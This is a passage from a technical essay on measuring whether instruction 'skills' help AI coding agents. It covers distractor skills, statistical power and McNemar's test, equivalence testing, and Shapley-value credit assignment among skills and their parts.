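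Kimi and Qwen ended 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points below their baselines. Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. This is plausible, but losses this small are weak evidence for it.

### Refining what the search returns

Liu and colleagues then tried two ways of improving the skills the search had found. In *query-specific refinement*, an agent reads the task and the skills, attempts the task, and judges its own result without access to the verifier. It then writes new skills for that task, keeping what worked and merging useful parts. In *query-agnostic refinement*, the agent never sees the task. It improves each skill separately by making up requests and comparing runs with and without the skill.

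They also tested both methods on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks that comes with no skills of its own. Here are Claude's pass rates:

| Skills | *SkillsBench*, hand-picked skills in the collection | *SkillsBench*, hand-picked skills removed | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 35.4% | 57.7% |
| Search results as found | 40.1% | 38.4% | 61.4% |
| Query-agnostic refinement | 42.0% | 37.4% | 63.3% |
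| Query-specific refinement | 48.2% | 37.9% | 65.5% |

On Terminal-Bench, the search raised the pass rate by 3.7 percentage points, and query-specific refinement added another 4.1. One task involved splitting a neural network across several processors. The search found one skill about splitting the network's weights and another about writing custom gradient functions. Claude opened only the first, and its program failed when run on more than one processor. Refinement combined the two into one skill, and Claude passed the task with it. Refinement also raised how often Claude opened any skill from 41% to 75%.

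The rise from 57.7% to 65.5% doesn't measure the value of the skills alone. The refining agent has already tried the task once, and its instructions are to add whatever it learned. The final run benefits from that attempt, while the baseline gets a single attempt with no notes. A fairer comparison would let the baseline agent make a trial attempt and write notes from it without any skills. On *SkillsBench* without the hand-picked skills, Claude also had a trial attempt but gained nothing, which suggests that the extra attempt isn't enough by itself. With the hand-picked skills in the collection, refinement lowered Kimi's pass rate from 33.5% to 26.7%.

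### Isolation and group modes

The distractor result shows why the other skills in the workspace matter. Kevin and colleagues build this into ACES by testing a skill in two modes:

- **Isolation mode.** The workspace contains only the skill under test, and the baseline workspace has no skills.
- **Group mode.** The workspace also contains the same decoy or supporting skills in both conditions. For the Git skill there are four, including one for sorting logs.

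The difference between the two lifts is what Kevin and colleagues call the routing premium:

routing premium = lift in group mode − lift in isolation mode

They treat a premium near zero, or below it, as a warning that the skill's name and description may not distinguish it from its neighbors. A negative premium does suggest this, but a premium of zero can also be the best realistic result. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate from 50% to 70% in isolation. Here are three invented outcomes in group mode:

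| What happens in group mode | Baseline | With the skill | Lift | Routing premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always picks the right skill | 50% | 70% | 20 pp | 0 pp |
| The agent picks it in 60% of runs and otherwise ignores all the skills | 50% | 62% | 12 pp | −8 pp |
| The agent always picks it, but follows a decoy when it is missing | 44% | 70% | 26 pp | +6 pp |

The premium is zero in the top row even though the description worked perfectly, and it is positive in the bottom row only because the decoys harmed the baseline. An author should therefore check the opening rate and both baselines before rewriting a description.

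In isolation mode, too, an agent can still ignore the skill, even though it is the only one in the workspace. The lift can therefore depend on whether the agent uses the skill, although Kevin and colleagues say it isolates the value of the skill's content. Telling the agent to load the skill, as Liu and colleagues do in their top condition, comes closer to measuring that value.

Selection is also harder when the decoys resemble the skill being tested. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports perfect selection from a library of 20 clearly different skills. When half the library consisted of close competitors to the other half, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. For a Git skill, a log-sorting decoy is therefore an easy test, and a second skill about version control would be much harder.

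### From 1 to 50 visible skills

Kevin and colleagues also tested how the number of visible skills affects an agent. They ran each of five skills in two harnesses, with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 skills visible.

As the number of visible skills rose from 1 to 20, the average lift in the composite ACES score stayed between 0.133 and 0.149, but the mean running time rose 75%, from 258 to 451 seconds. With 50 skills visible, the mean running time reached 1,290 seconds, five times as long as with one. The pass rate with the skill under test was 55%, down from 72.5% when it was the only one visible.

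Kevin and colleagues don't report the lift at 50 skills. If the baseline agents also did worse in the crowded workspace, the skill could have kept much of its lift. The result is still useful to someone deciding only whether to install 50 skills at once, because slower agents and more failures are bad whether or not the lift shrank. But five skills are too few to set a general limit on library size.

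### Whether discovery is the bottleneck

Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is "usually not the bottleneck" in *SkillsBench*. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, agents opened at least one of the task's skills in an average of 73% of runs, with a range of 46% to 99%. About two-thirds of the failures with skills available, calculated from their figures, happened in runs where the agent had opened one. That supports their conclusion, although opening one skill is a lenient standard because most of the tasks come with several.

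The "in the wild" results mostly agree with those of Li and colleagues where the two studies' conditions match, despite seeming to contradict them. With only hand-picked skills in the workspace, Claude Opus 4.6 opened a skill in 62% of runs, close to the 68% that Li and colleagues found for Opus 4.7 in the same harness. Forcing Opus 4.6 to load every skill raised its pass rate by just 4.2 pp, and it still failed 45% of the time. When the workspace contains only relevant skills, most failures have causes other than the agent not opening a skill. Discovery becomes a much bigger problem when other skills are also present or when the agent has to search for the right one.

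Liu, Chen and Zhang tested this directly by adding irrelevant skills to 82 *SkillsBench* tasks and changing nothing else. They used three open-weight models and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed:

| Irrelevant skills added | Share of the needed skills that agents opened | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 38.6% |

The models solved 29.2% of tasks without any skills. Skills raised that by 22.4 percentage points, but by only 9.4 points when 1,000 irrelevant skills were added. The first 100 irrelevant skills reduced the gain by only 2.2 points, even though agents were already opening far fewer of the skills they needed. A tester who looked only at the tasks solved would have missed this early drop in skill use.

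Agents mostly opened fewer skills or none, and rarely opened the wrong one. Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with libraries of up to 30 skills. When Liu, Chen and Zhang showed the models the full list of over 1,000 skills and asked them only to choose, the models still picked 73.9% of the needed skills. The agents failed because they had to choose skills while also doing the task.

The length of the list wasn't the main cause either. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 63.9% of the skills they needed, up from 18.6%. Ten tasks are a small sample, but the difference is large.

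The library size at which selection breaks down varies by model. *SkillCoach* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash became clearly worse at selecting skills with about 26 distractors, while another model did not until there were about 194. The similarity of the skills also matters, which probably explains why a few distractors hurt Claude's performance in the "in the wild" study while 19 extra skills barely changed the lift in ACES. Liu, Ji and colleagues took their distractors from a search for the task, so the distractors looked relevant.

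A harness can avoid much of the loss by choosing skills before the agent starts work. Liu, Chen and Zhang had a model read the list of skills and give the agent at most five. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this brought the share of tasks solved back to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. It also cut token use per run from 1.97 million to 547,000, because the agent no longer had the whole list in its context at every step. The selection took a median of 19 seconds and sometimes left out a skill the agent needed. On average, the agent could see 1.78 of the 2.52 relevant skills for each task.

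## How many runs a trustworthy result needs

The same agent can open a skill on one run, ignore it on the next, and pass or fail either way. If the expense skill shows a lift of 6 percentage points, the skill may have caused all or none of it. How far a tester can trust the figure depends mostly on how many tasks and runs it is based on.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise is the model's own randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable, and in one harness it lowered the score of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against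 lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty, because another set of workbooks, equally typical of the office's work, might contain more foreign receipts and give a different lift.

Graders vary too. When Kevin and colleagues had three models rate the written quality of 145 skills, the strictest and the most lenient judge were about 1.5 points apart on a scale of 0 to 10. A constant difference like this cancels out if the same judge grades the runs with and without the skill, but inconsistent grading doesn't.

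Finally, infrastructure failures can affect results. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 tasks in a programming benchmark for two of its models. In the ACES study, one apparent loss occurred because the run with the skill produced no score, while the baseline run finished. More runs will average out random crashes, but not crashes that the skill itself causes.

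The error bars that testers report often understate the total. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average.)

### What pairing removes

Suppose a tester has 200 workbooks, some easy and some hard, and the agent passes half of them whether or not it has the skill. If the tester gives 100 to the agent with the skill and the other 100 to the agent without it, one side might get more of the easy ones, and the standard error of the lift is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or 7.1 percentage points.

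If both sides get the same 100 workbooks and their outcomes differ on 20 of them, the standard error falls to √(0.20/100), or 4.5 pp, with the same total number of runs. Without pairing, the tester would need 250 workbooks on each side to match that.

Miller calls this reduction "free". It works whenever the same tasks are easy or hard for both sides, which is likely here because both sides are the same agent. Pairing can't remove the randomness of each run or the differences in how much the skill helps from task to task.

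### McNemar's test

For pass-or-fail results, the standard paired test is one that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It starts from a table of paired outcomes, such as the 240 pairs that Guo and colleagues ran:

| | Passed without the skill | Failed without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Failed with the skill | 7 | 6 |

In 210 of the pairs, both runs had the same outcome, so these pairs can't show which side is better. The test uses only the other 30. If the skills did nothing, each of those would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. Thirty fair tosses split 23 to 7, or more unevenly, only about 0.5% of the time (p = 0.005). By convention, a result is significant if p is below 5%. For larger numbers, a quick approximation is

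(gains − losses)² / (gains + losses) = 16² / 30 = 8.5

which is significant if it exceeds 3.84.

The pairs that agree still affect the size of the lift. If Guo and colleagues had run another 1,000 pairs and all of them had agreed, p would still be 0.005, but the lift would be 1.3 percentage points instead of 6.7. A report therefore needs both the p-value and the lift.

The test also needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, however good the skill is. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) compares ways of giving an agent a recorded demonstration. On 43 tasks, two of the conditions disagreed six times, always in the same direction, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031. Five disagreements would have given 0.063. If a company has 20 test tasks and the conditions disagree on a fifth of them, it will have about four disagreements, which is too few.

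### Choosing the number of tasks

A tester can calculate the necessary number of tasks before running any of them. For tasks run once on each side, a simplified version of Miller's formula is

number of tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × share of pairs that disagree / lift²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, which requires the measured lift to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 0.84 comes from the *power*, the chance that the test will detect a real lift of the stated size. If the true lift is 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, the measured lift will exceed that threshold 80% of the time.

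To detect a lift of 5 pp when 20% of pairs disagree, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 625 tasks. Here are the numbers for other lifts:

| True lift | Tasks needed if 20% of pairs disagree | Tasks needed if 40% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 15 pp | 70 | 140 |
| 10 pp | 160 | 310 |
| 5 pp | 625 | 1,250 |
| 2 pp | 3,900 | 7,800 |

Halving the lift quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. Reliably detecting a lift of 5 pp takes 625 pairs, which would cost about $7,500 at the prices Li and colleagues recorded for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Few people who write a single skill will spend that much to test it.

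The formula can also give the smallest lift that a test would reliably detect. With 87 tasks, as in *SkillsBench*, and one run per side, that lift is 2.8 × √(0.20/87), or about 13 pp. Li and colleagues ran each task three times per side, which could lower it to 7 or 8 pp at best. Their average lift of 16.6 pp across 18 combinations of model and harness is well above that, but the smallest lift for any one combination, 4.1 pp, is below it.

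The share of pairs that disagree is hard to guess, so it's best to estimate it from a small pilot. It was 12.5% for Guo and colleagues and 8% for Huang, but both used short tasks, and pairs may well disagree more often on long agent tasks.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use power analysis and to balance the number of test items and trials against their budget. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about agents, also recommends doing a power analysis before running the test.

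### Why repeats can't replace tasks

A tester with only 20 tasks might run each of them 30 times instead of finding 600 tasks. This will measure the lift on those 20 tasks very precisely. But if the skill happens to suit them unusually well, every repeat will contain the same error. In Miller's framework,

variance of the measured lift = (variation in true lift between tasks + run noise / repeats) / number of tasks

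where variance is the square of the standard error. Repeats shrink only the run noise, while additional tasks shrink everything.

Miller gives an example with 198 questions and plausible but invented noise levels. Asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited repeats would only lower it to 6.6 points. Ten repeats of 198 questions on both sides of the comparison make 3,960 runs. If the tester used those runs to ask 1,980 different questions once per side, the smallest detectable difference would be about 4.2 points.

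Wang (2025) is more optimistic about repeats in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in their answers usually added more noise than differences between questions did. For typical pairs on a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance was 11 pp without pairing, 8 pp with pairing, and 2 to 4 pp with pairing and many repeats. Repeats may help less when measuring skills, because a skill can help a lot on one task and not at all on the next, whereas two models of similar ability tend to succeed on the same questions. In *SkillsBench*, the lift on individual tasks ranged from −7.4 to 92.6 pp.

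Whether this variation between tasks matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on similar questions in general. Repeated runs are enough to estimate benchmark accuracy, but an estimate of generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the questions are only a sample. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs are enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points on their benchmark, and 36 to detect a difference of 1 point. They count only run-to-run noise, so those numbers apply to benchmark accuracy. Someone who wants to know whether a skill will help with next month's workbooks needs generalized accuracy.

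Repeats are still useful when tasks are scarce, and they show how consistent the agent is. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run but only 15.5% in all five attempts. A skill that makes an agent more consistent may be valuable even if it improves the average result only modestly. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests for greater consistency by applying McNemar's test to whether the agent passed every repeat of a task.

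For an ordinary lift, the tester should average the repeats of each task first and then compare the averages, as Miller recommends. *AgentRewind* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, does this with 82 tasks and warns that treating each run as an independent observation makes a test "too ready to declare significance". Huang's majority vote over three runs also avoids counting repeats as separate tasks, but it can distort the size of the lift. If a skill raises an agent's chance of passing a task from 40% to 60%, its chance of passing the majority vote rises from 35% to 65%, so a lift of 20 pp looks like 30 pp.

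### Tasks that belong together

Different tasks can also be less independent than they look. The 947 pairs in the ACES study come from only 58 skills, an average of 16 pairs per skill. If a skill is well written, most of its pairs will probably show a gain, so the tester learns less from the sixteenth pair than from the first.

Kevin and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average lift as if all the pairs were independent, and got [0.1967, 0.2301]. Then they resampled whole skills, a form of bootstrapping. A computer draws 58 skills at random from the 58, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs of each skill it draws. It calculates the average lift, repeats the process many times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This interval was [0.1898, 0.2350], which is 35% wider. The lift is still clearly positive, but the extra width means that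 the 947 pairs are only about as informative as 520 independent ones would be.

The correction can be much larger. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that makes paired comparisons with this correction.

What to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about one skill, the tester can resample its tasks, or groups of tasks if several use the same files. For a claim about skills in general, the tester has to resample skills. The p-value of 0.005 for the 240 pairs above doesn't account for the fact that those pairs cover only 20 skills. If two excellent skills produced most of the gains, the evidence that skills help in general would be much weaker than the p-value suggests.

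The same problem arises when several models attempt the same task. Huang's nine models and 56 tasks make 504 pairs, and his McNemar tests treat all of them as independent. His confidence intervals are more reliable than those tests because they resample the 56 tasks.

### Picking a winner

Suppose a company tests 50 skills and wants to install the best one. All 50 are useless, and the standard error of each measured lift is 5 pp. Some skills will get lucky, and the company will pick the luckiest:

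| Useless skills tested | Average apparent lift of the best | Chance that at least one shows a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 pp | 2.5% |
| 10 | 8 pp | 22% |
| 50 | 11 pp | 72% |
| 200 | 14 pp | 99% |

The best of the 50 will appear to add about 11 percentage points, and the company could easily report this as a significant improvement. The same thing happens when an author tests 50 drafts of one skill and keeps the highest-scoring one.

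The remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks. Its earlier luck won't carry over, so the second measurement will average zero. Rerunning the old tasks is less effective, because it removes the luck of the runs but not the luck of having tasks that suit the skill. The company should report only the second result, since averaging it with the first would bring back part of the exaggeration.

Skills that really help also look better than they are after this kind of selection. If true lifts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 pp, the same size as the chance error, the best-looking of 50 skills will seem to add about 16 pp but really add about 8.

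Testers can also require stronger evidence when they make many comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 50 skills would need p below 0.1%. *AgentRewind* uses a slightly less strict version for its 12 tests. Such corrections prevent most false winners, but they don't adjust the winner's measured lift.

Even a test of one skill can exaggerate the skill's benefit if people pay attention only to statistically significant results. If a test has 87 tasks and the outcomes with and without the skill differ on 20% of them, the measured lift has to reach 9.4 percentage points to be significant. If the true lift is 5 points, the test has only an 18% chance of detecting it, and any significant positive result will be at least 9.4 points, nearly twice the true lift.

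### When the result isn't significant

The same test would miss the 5 pp lift more than four times out of five, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a skill is useless. In Huang's comparison, the full skill turned 19 failures into passes and 23 passes into failures (p = 0.644). Chance could easily explain that difference, but the skill could also have helped or hurt slightly.

To show that an effect is too small to matter, the tester needs an *equivalence test*:

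1. Before running anything, choose the smallest lift that would matter, such as 5 pp in either direction.
2. Measure the lift and calculate its 90% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 pp, conclude that the effect is too small to matter.

The 90% interval gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring the effect too small. Huang reports a 95% interval of −3.8 to +2.0 pp, which is roughly −3.2 to +1.6 pp at 90%. His skills would pass an equivalence test with a 5 pp margin but narrowly fail one with a 3 pp margin. Someone who would install the skills only for a gain of at least 3 pp can already decide against them, because the whole interval is below that. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would invalidate the test, since the tester could always pick one that gives the desired answer.

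Showing that a skill has little or no effect takes about as much data as detecting an effect. If runs with and without the skill disagree on 20% of tasks, about 685 tasks give an 80% chance of showing that a useless skill's effect is smaller than 5 percentage points.

The tasks also have to be hard enough for the skill to help. If the agent passes nearly all of them with or without the skill, the interval will be narrow only because the tasks are too easy. Huang's interval for the medium-difficulty tasks alone was far too wide to show equivalence.

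A positive control can reveal this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on an earlier method that combines positive controls with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A skill tester can run a null test by comparing two sets of baseline runs. If the sets differ by more than expected by chance, something other than the skill is changing between runs.

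## Dividing the credit among skills and their parts

It can be unclear which skill produced a lift, even when the lift is large and statistically solid. If an office installs two skills together and its agent's pass rate rises from 40% to 60%, the pair adds 20 percentage points, but the office still doesn't know which skill to keep if it can maintain only one. Skill authors have the same problem when they want to shorten a single skill without losing the parts that make it work.

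### Two skills and four conditions

Two skills give four possible workspaces: neither skill, A alone, B alone, and both. Here are invented pass rates for two kinds of pair. In the pair of duplicates, both skills contain the company's cost codes. In the pair of partners, skill A turns scanned receipts into a data file and skill B fills in the workbook from that file.

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
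|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partners | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% |

The simplest way to assign credit is *leave-one-out*, which credits a skill with the drop in score when the tester removes only that skill. Removing one duplicate doesn't change the score, because the other still supplies the codes, so leave-one-out credits each duplicate with 0 points even though the pair added 20. An office that deleted both skills on this evidence would lose all 20 points. Leave-one-out gives the partners too much credit. Removing either one drops the pass rate from 60% to 40%, so each is credited with 20 points, for a total of 40, which is twice what the pair added.

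Testing each skill alone produces the opposite errors. The duplicates get 20 points each and the partners get nothing.

Both methods fail because the skills interact. The size of the interaction is

interaction = both − A alone − B alone + neither

which is −20 for the duplicates and +20 for the partners. If it is zero, the effects simply add up and leave-one-out is correct.

*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) gives a real example, from an agent that learns from its own past runs. The experiment switched feedback on and off separately for the agent's stored facts and its skills. The agent succeeded in 358 of 600 runs with neither kind of feedback, 343 of 600 with skill feedback alone, 362 of 600 with fact feedback alone, and 379 of 600 with both. The interaction is (379 − 343 − 362 + 358) / 600, or 5.3 percentage points. Leave-one-out credits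 skill feedback with 2.8 points and fact feedback with 6.0, for a total of 8.8, although adding both raised the success rate by only 3.5 points.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a lift takes about four times as many runs in total, because the formula for an interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two. If the runs in this example were independent, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4 points, so the 5.3 could be due to chance.

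### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a different rule, for dividing a group's winnings among its members. An evaluator can apply it to skills by supposing they are installed one at a time and crediting each with the resulting rise in score. Since that rise can depend on the order, a skill's *Shapley value* is its average rise over all possible orders.

Two skills can be added in only two orders. A duplicate adds 20 points if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 10 points. A partner adds 0 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is also 10. In both cases, the two values add up to the 20 points that the pair contributed.

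The rule also works for less simple cases, such as the expense and PDF skills from the discussion of bundles. The pass rate was 20% with neither skill, 25% with the expense skill, 50% with the PDF skill and 80% with both. The expense skill adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17.5 points. The PDF skill adds 30 points if it comes first and 55 if it comes second, so its value is 42.5. The two values sum to 60 points, the lift of the bundle.

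For n skills, write v(S) for the score when the workspace contains the set of skills S. The Shapley value of skill i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is what skill i adds to the skills in S. The first is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly those skills come before i. With two skills, this fraction is one half whether S is empty or contains the other skill.

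Four requirements, or axioms, lead to this formula:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the lift of all the skills together.
- **Symmetry.** Two skills that add the same amount to every possible workspace get the same value.
- **Null player.** A skill that never changes the score gets zero.
- **Linearity.** If the score is an average over tasks, a skill's value is the average of its values on the individual tasks.

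Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four. Leave-one-out breaks efficiency.

### Why a fair share doesn't settle what to keep

Each duplicate and each partner has a Shapley value of 10, but removing a duplicate leaves the score unchanged, while removing a partner lowers it by 20 points. The leave-one-out figure is the right one for an office that wants to uninstall one skill, because it measures the effect of that change. The Shapley value is better for splitting credit, or for a first look at which skills matter when several may be removed.

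A skill's value also depends on which other skills are present. Suppose the office adds a third skill with the same cost codes. Whichever of the three arrives first now gets all 20 points, so each has a value of 6.7. Skill A's value has dropped from 10 even though A hasn't changed. If a marketplace paid authors by Shapley value, A's author could publish the skill twice and be paid for 13.3 points instead of 10. This is a realistic problem, since about half of the public skill files on GitHub are exact copies.

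Some of the imagined workspaces may also be irrelevant. The expense skill's value of 17.5 is the average of 5 points without the PDF skill and 30 points with it. An office that will always have the PDF skill should use only the 30-point figure.

Computing exact values also requires a score for every possible set of skills, so n skills need 2ⁿ conditions. Ten skills need 1,024 conditions, and twenty need more than a million.

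### Skills that do the same job

Duplicate skills are common in real workspaces. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. They estimate that 23.5% of installed skills do the same job as another skill installed alongside them.

They then tested 312 pairs of such skills with three Claude models. They gave the agent skill A alone, a similar skill B alone, both, or A with an unrelated skill. Besides task completion, they measured how many of A's distinctive requirements the agent met, that is, those a competent model wouldn't normally meet without reading A. For example, one skill for saving progress notes forbids any change to the project's version history. With that skill alone, the agent completed the task by writing the note and left the history untouched. When a similar skill was also present,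 the agent also completed the task, but it used the similar skill and committed the work, and its reply didn't name the skill it had used.

Adding a similar skill, B, reduced the share of runs that used skill A by 19.9 percentage points. Adding an unrelated skill reduced it by 5.9 points, so most of the loss came from B's similarity to A rather than from the presence of another skill. Task completion didn't fall, but the share of A's distinctive requirements that agents met fell by 2.6 points, or by 5.6 points for requirements that B doesn't share.

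The credit for A therefore depends heavily on the measure. Removing A from the pair lowers task completion by about 1 point, so leave-one-out would give A almost no credit on that measure. Removing A lowers the score on A's own requirements by about 8 points, which is the more relevant figure for a team that installed A to keep agents away from its version history. The experiment didn't test agents without either skill, so it can't give Shapley values for these pairs.

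Two skills can also interfere with each other without contradicting each other. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes two skills for writing commit messages, the short notes that go with each change to a codebase. Most of their rules are compatible. When both skills were loaded, in either order, the model followed all six rules of one and ignored the other's rules except one they shared. When the researchers merged the two skills into one file, the model followed the rules of both.

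A pair of skills therefore has no single joint score, because the result depends on how the two are combined. Cheng and colleagues found the same with larger groups. The same set of skills helped more when arranged as a plan of stages, or as a graph showing which steps depend on which others, than as a plain sequence. This was true for all three combinations of model and harness they tested.

### Conflicts, repetition and ambiguity

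*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the damage from three kinds of interaction. A *hard conflict* is a pair of instructions that an agent can't obey together. A *soft conflict* is a pair of competing preferences, such as short code and extensive comments, that make it unclear what the agent should do. *Redundancy* is the same requirement stated more than once.

They generated artificial skills from 12 pieces of coding advice, some chosen to clash, such as "write pure functions" and "organize everything in classes". The model DeepSeek-V3.2 then solved 164 short programming tasks, 20 times in each condition:

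| Skills in the prompt | Tasks solved | Change from a single skill |
|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 82.3% | |
| Several, with soft conflicts | 77.6% | −4.7 pp |
| Several, with redundancy | 75.8% | −6.5 pp |
| Several, with hard conflicts | 71.6% | −10.7 pp |
| Several, with all three | 63.1% | −19.2 pp |

Redundancy lowered performance more than ambiguity did, which is surprising because repeating an instruction shouldn't confuse anyone. In the invented example above, the second duplicate was harmless. Part of the loss may come from the extra text, but the experiment had no placebo of matched length to test this. The three separate losses add up to 21.9 points, slightly more than the 19.2 points lost with all three together. The researchers conclude that the penalties aren't additive, but they nearly are, since the gap is only 2.7 points.

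The table probably overstates the problem for ordinary skills, because the researchers designed these conditions to cause trouble. They also collected three pools of five public skills each, for spreadsheets, web browsing and software engineering. Their system examined 2,580 pairs of instructions from different skills in the same pool and found 239 soft conflicts, 37 redundancies and 7 hard conflicts. The system misses some conflicts (it caught 50 of 60 incompatible pairs in a test against human labels), but hard conflicts still seem to be rare in these pools, while competing preferences are fairly common.

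Combining real skills carelessly can still cancel their benefit. On a benchmark of 400 spreadsheet tasks, pasting the five spreadsheet skills together gave a worse result than using no skills. *SkillFusion* mainly proposes a better way to merge them. The system extracts each instruction along with the situation it applies to, then compares instructions across skills. When two instructions directly conflict, it writes a rule for when each applies or gives one of them priority. It replaces competing preferences with wording that respects both, and keeps the more specific of two redundant instructions. For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends the openpyxl library, while another requires Python's standard library. The merged skill can specify openpyxl for editing workbooks and the standard library for auditing them.

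The merged skills solved 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points more tasks than skills merged by a model that only rewrote, criticized and revised the text. On the spreadsheet and web tasks, they also beat the best single skill for each task, even though choosing that skill after seeing the results let the single skills benefit from lucky runs. The combination was therefore more useful on those tasks than any single skill in it, which testing the skills one at a time could not have shown.

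### The number of skills per task

A person deciding how many skills to install might look for guidance in *SkillsBench*, which reports the lift by the number of skills supplied with each task:

| Skills supplied | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 32.2% | 50.2% | +18.0 pp |
| 2 or 3 | 43 | 34.4% | 53.4% | +19.0 pp |
| 4 or more | 21 | 34.8% | 44.9% | +10.1 pp |

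Li and colleagues suggest that four or more skills create overhead or give conflicting guidance. This could be true, but each row covers different tasks, and nobody tested the same task with two skills and then with four. A task may come with five skills because it has five difficult stages, and an agent with good advice on all of them can still fail at one. The pass rates without skills are nearly equal across rows, so the tasks in the last row weren't harder for an unaided agent, but they may have been harder to help with.

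The difference could also be chance. The ten largest lifts average 67 pp, while the average over all 87 tasks is 16.6 pp, so the standard deviation of the lift across tasks must be at least 18 pp. The 8.5 pp gap between the 21 tasks with four or more skills and the other 66 is therefore at most about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

An experiment on how the number of skills affects performance would keep the tasks fixed. For a task with four skills, a tester could run all 16 combinations, or at least compare randomly chosen sets of one, two, three and four skills. Li and colleagues leave the question of how skills combine to future work.

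*SkillFusion* does include a test with fixed tasks. With four artificial skills in the prompt, increasing the total instructions from 20 to 140 cut the share of programming tasks solved from 70.6% to 27.9%. When the skills were merged first, the share fell only from 82.5% to 70.8%. This is clear evidence that many instructions can hurt performance. But the short programming tasks didn't need any of the advice, so the extra instructions had little chance to help. The result doesn't show that four skills are too many for a task that needs all four.

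### How SkillSV values the parts of a skill

The same methods can divide a single skill's effect among its rules, examples and scripts. Removing one part at a time can overstate their combined contribution, as it did with the partners above. In the earlier ablation of web development skills, the contributions of the sections measured this way added up to more than twice the effect of the whole skill.

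*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is not by the SkillsBench group, presents a method for this called SkillSV. It first splits the skill into units. Each top-level list item is a unit, together with anything indented beneath it, and so is each script or reference file. Headings aren't units, but each one stays as long as something under it does. The name and description at the top form a unit that is always present during the valuation, because the agent needs them to find the skill.

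The next step is to record which units need which others. An instruction to run a script needs the script, and the rows of a table need its header. Simple rules find these dependencies without a language model, by looking for signs such as links, file names, and code that uses a definition from elsewhere. The aim is to avoid testing broken documents. If a tester deletes the expense skill's checking script but leaves the instruction to run it, the agent may waste time looking for the file, and the drop in score will partly measure that confusion.

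SkillSV then draws random orders for adding the units back. In a valid order, each unit comes after any units it depends on. Units from the same section must also stay together where possible, to avoid showing the agent scattered fragments of several sections.

These restrictions change what the values mean. Suppose a script is useless until an instruction tells the agent to run it, and the two together add 20 points. An ordinary Shapley value would give each 10. Under the restrictions, the script always comes first and adds nothing, so the instruction gets all 20. An author who saw only the values might delete the script and lose all 20 points. The restricted values make sense only alongside the list of dependencies.

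SkillSV builds each order by picking at random among the units that could come next, which makes some valid orders more likely than others. Suppose there are three units, x, y and z, and y needs x. The valid orders are xyz, xzy and zxy. SkillSV starts with z half the time, and x and then y must follow, so zxy comes up twice as often as each of the others. The SkillSV researchers acknowledge that another way of drawing orders would give different values.

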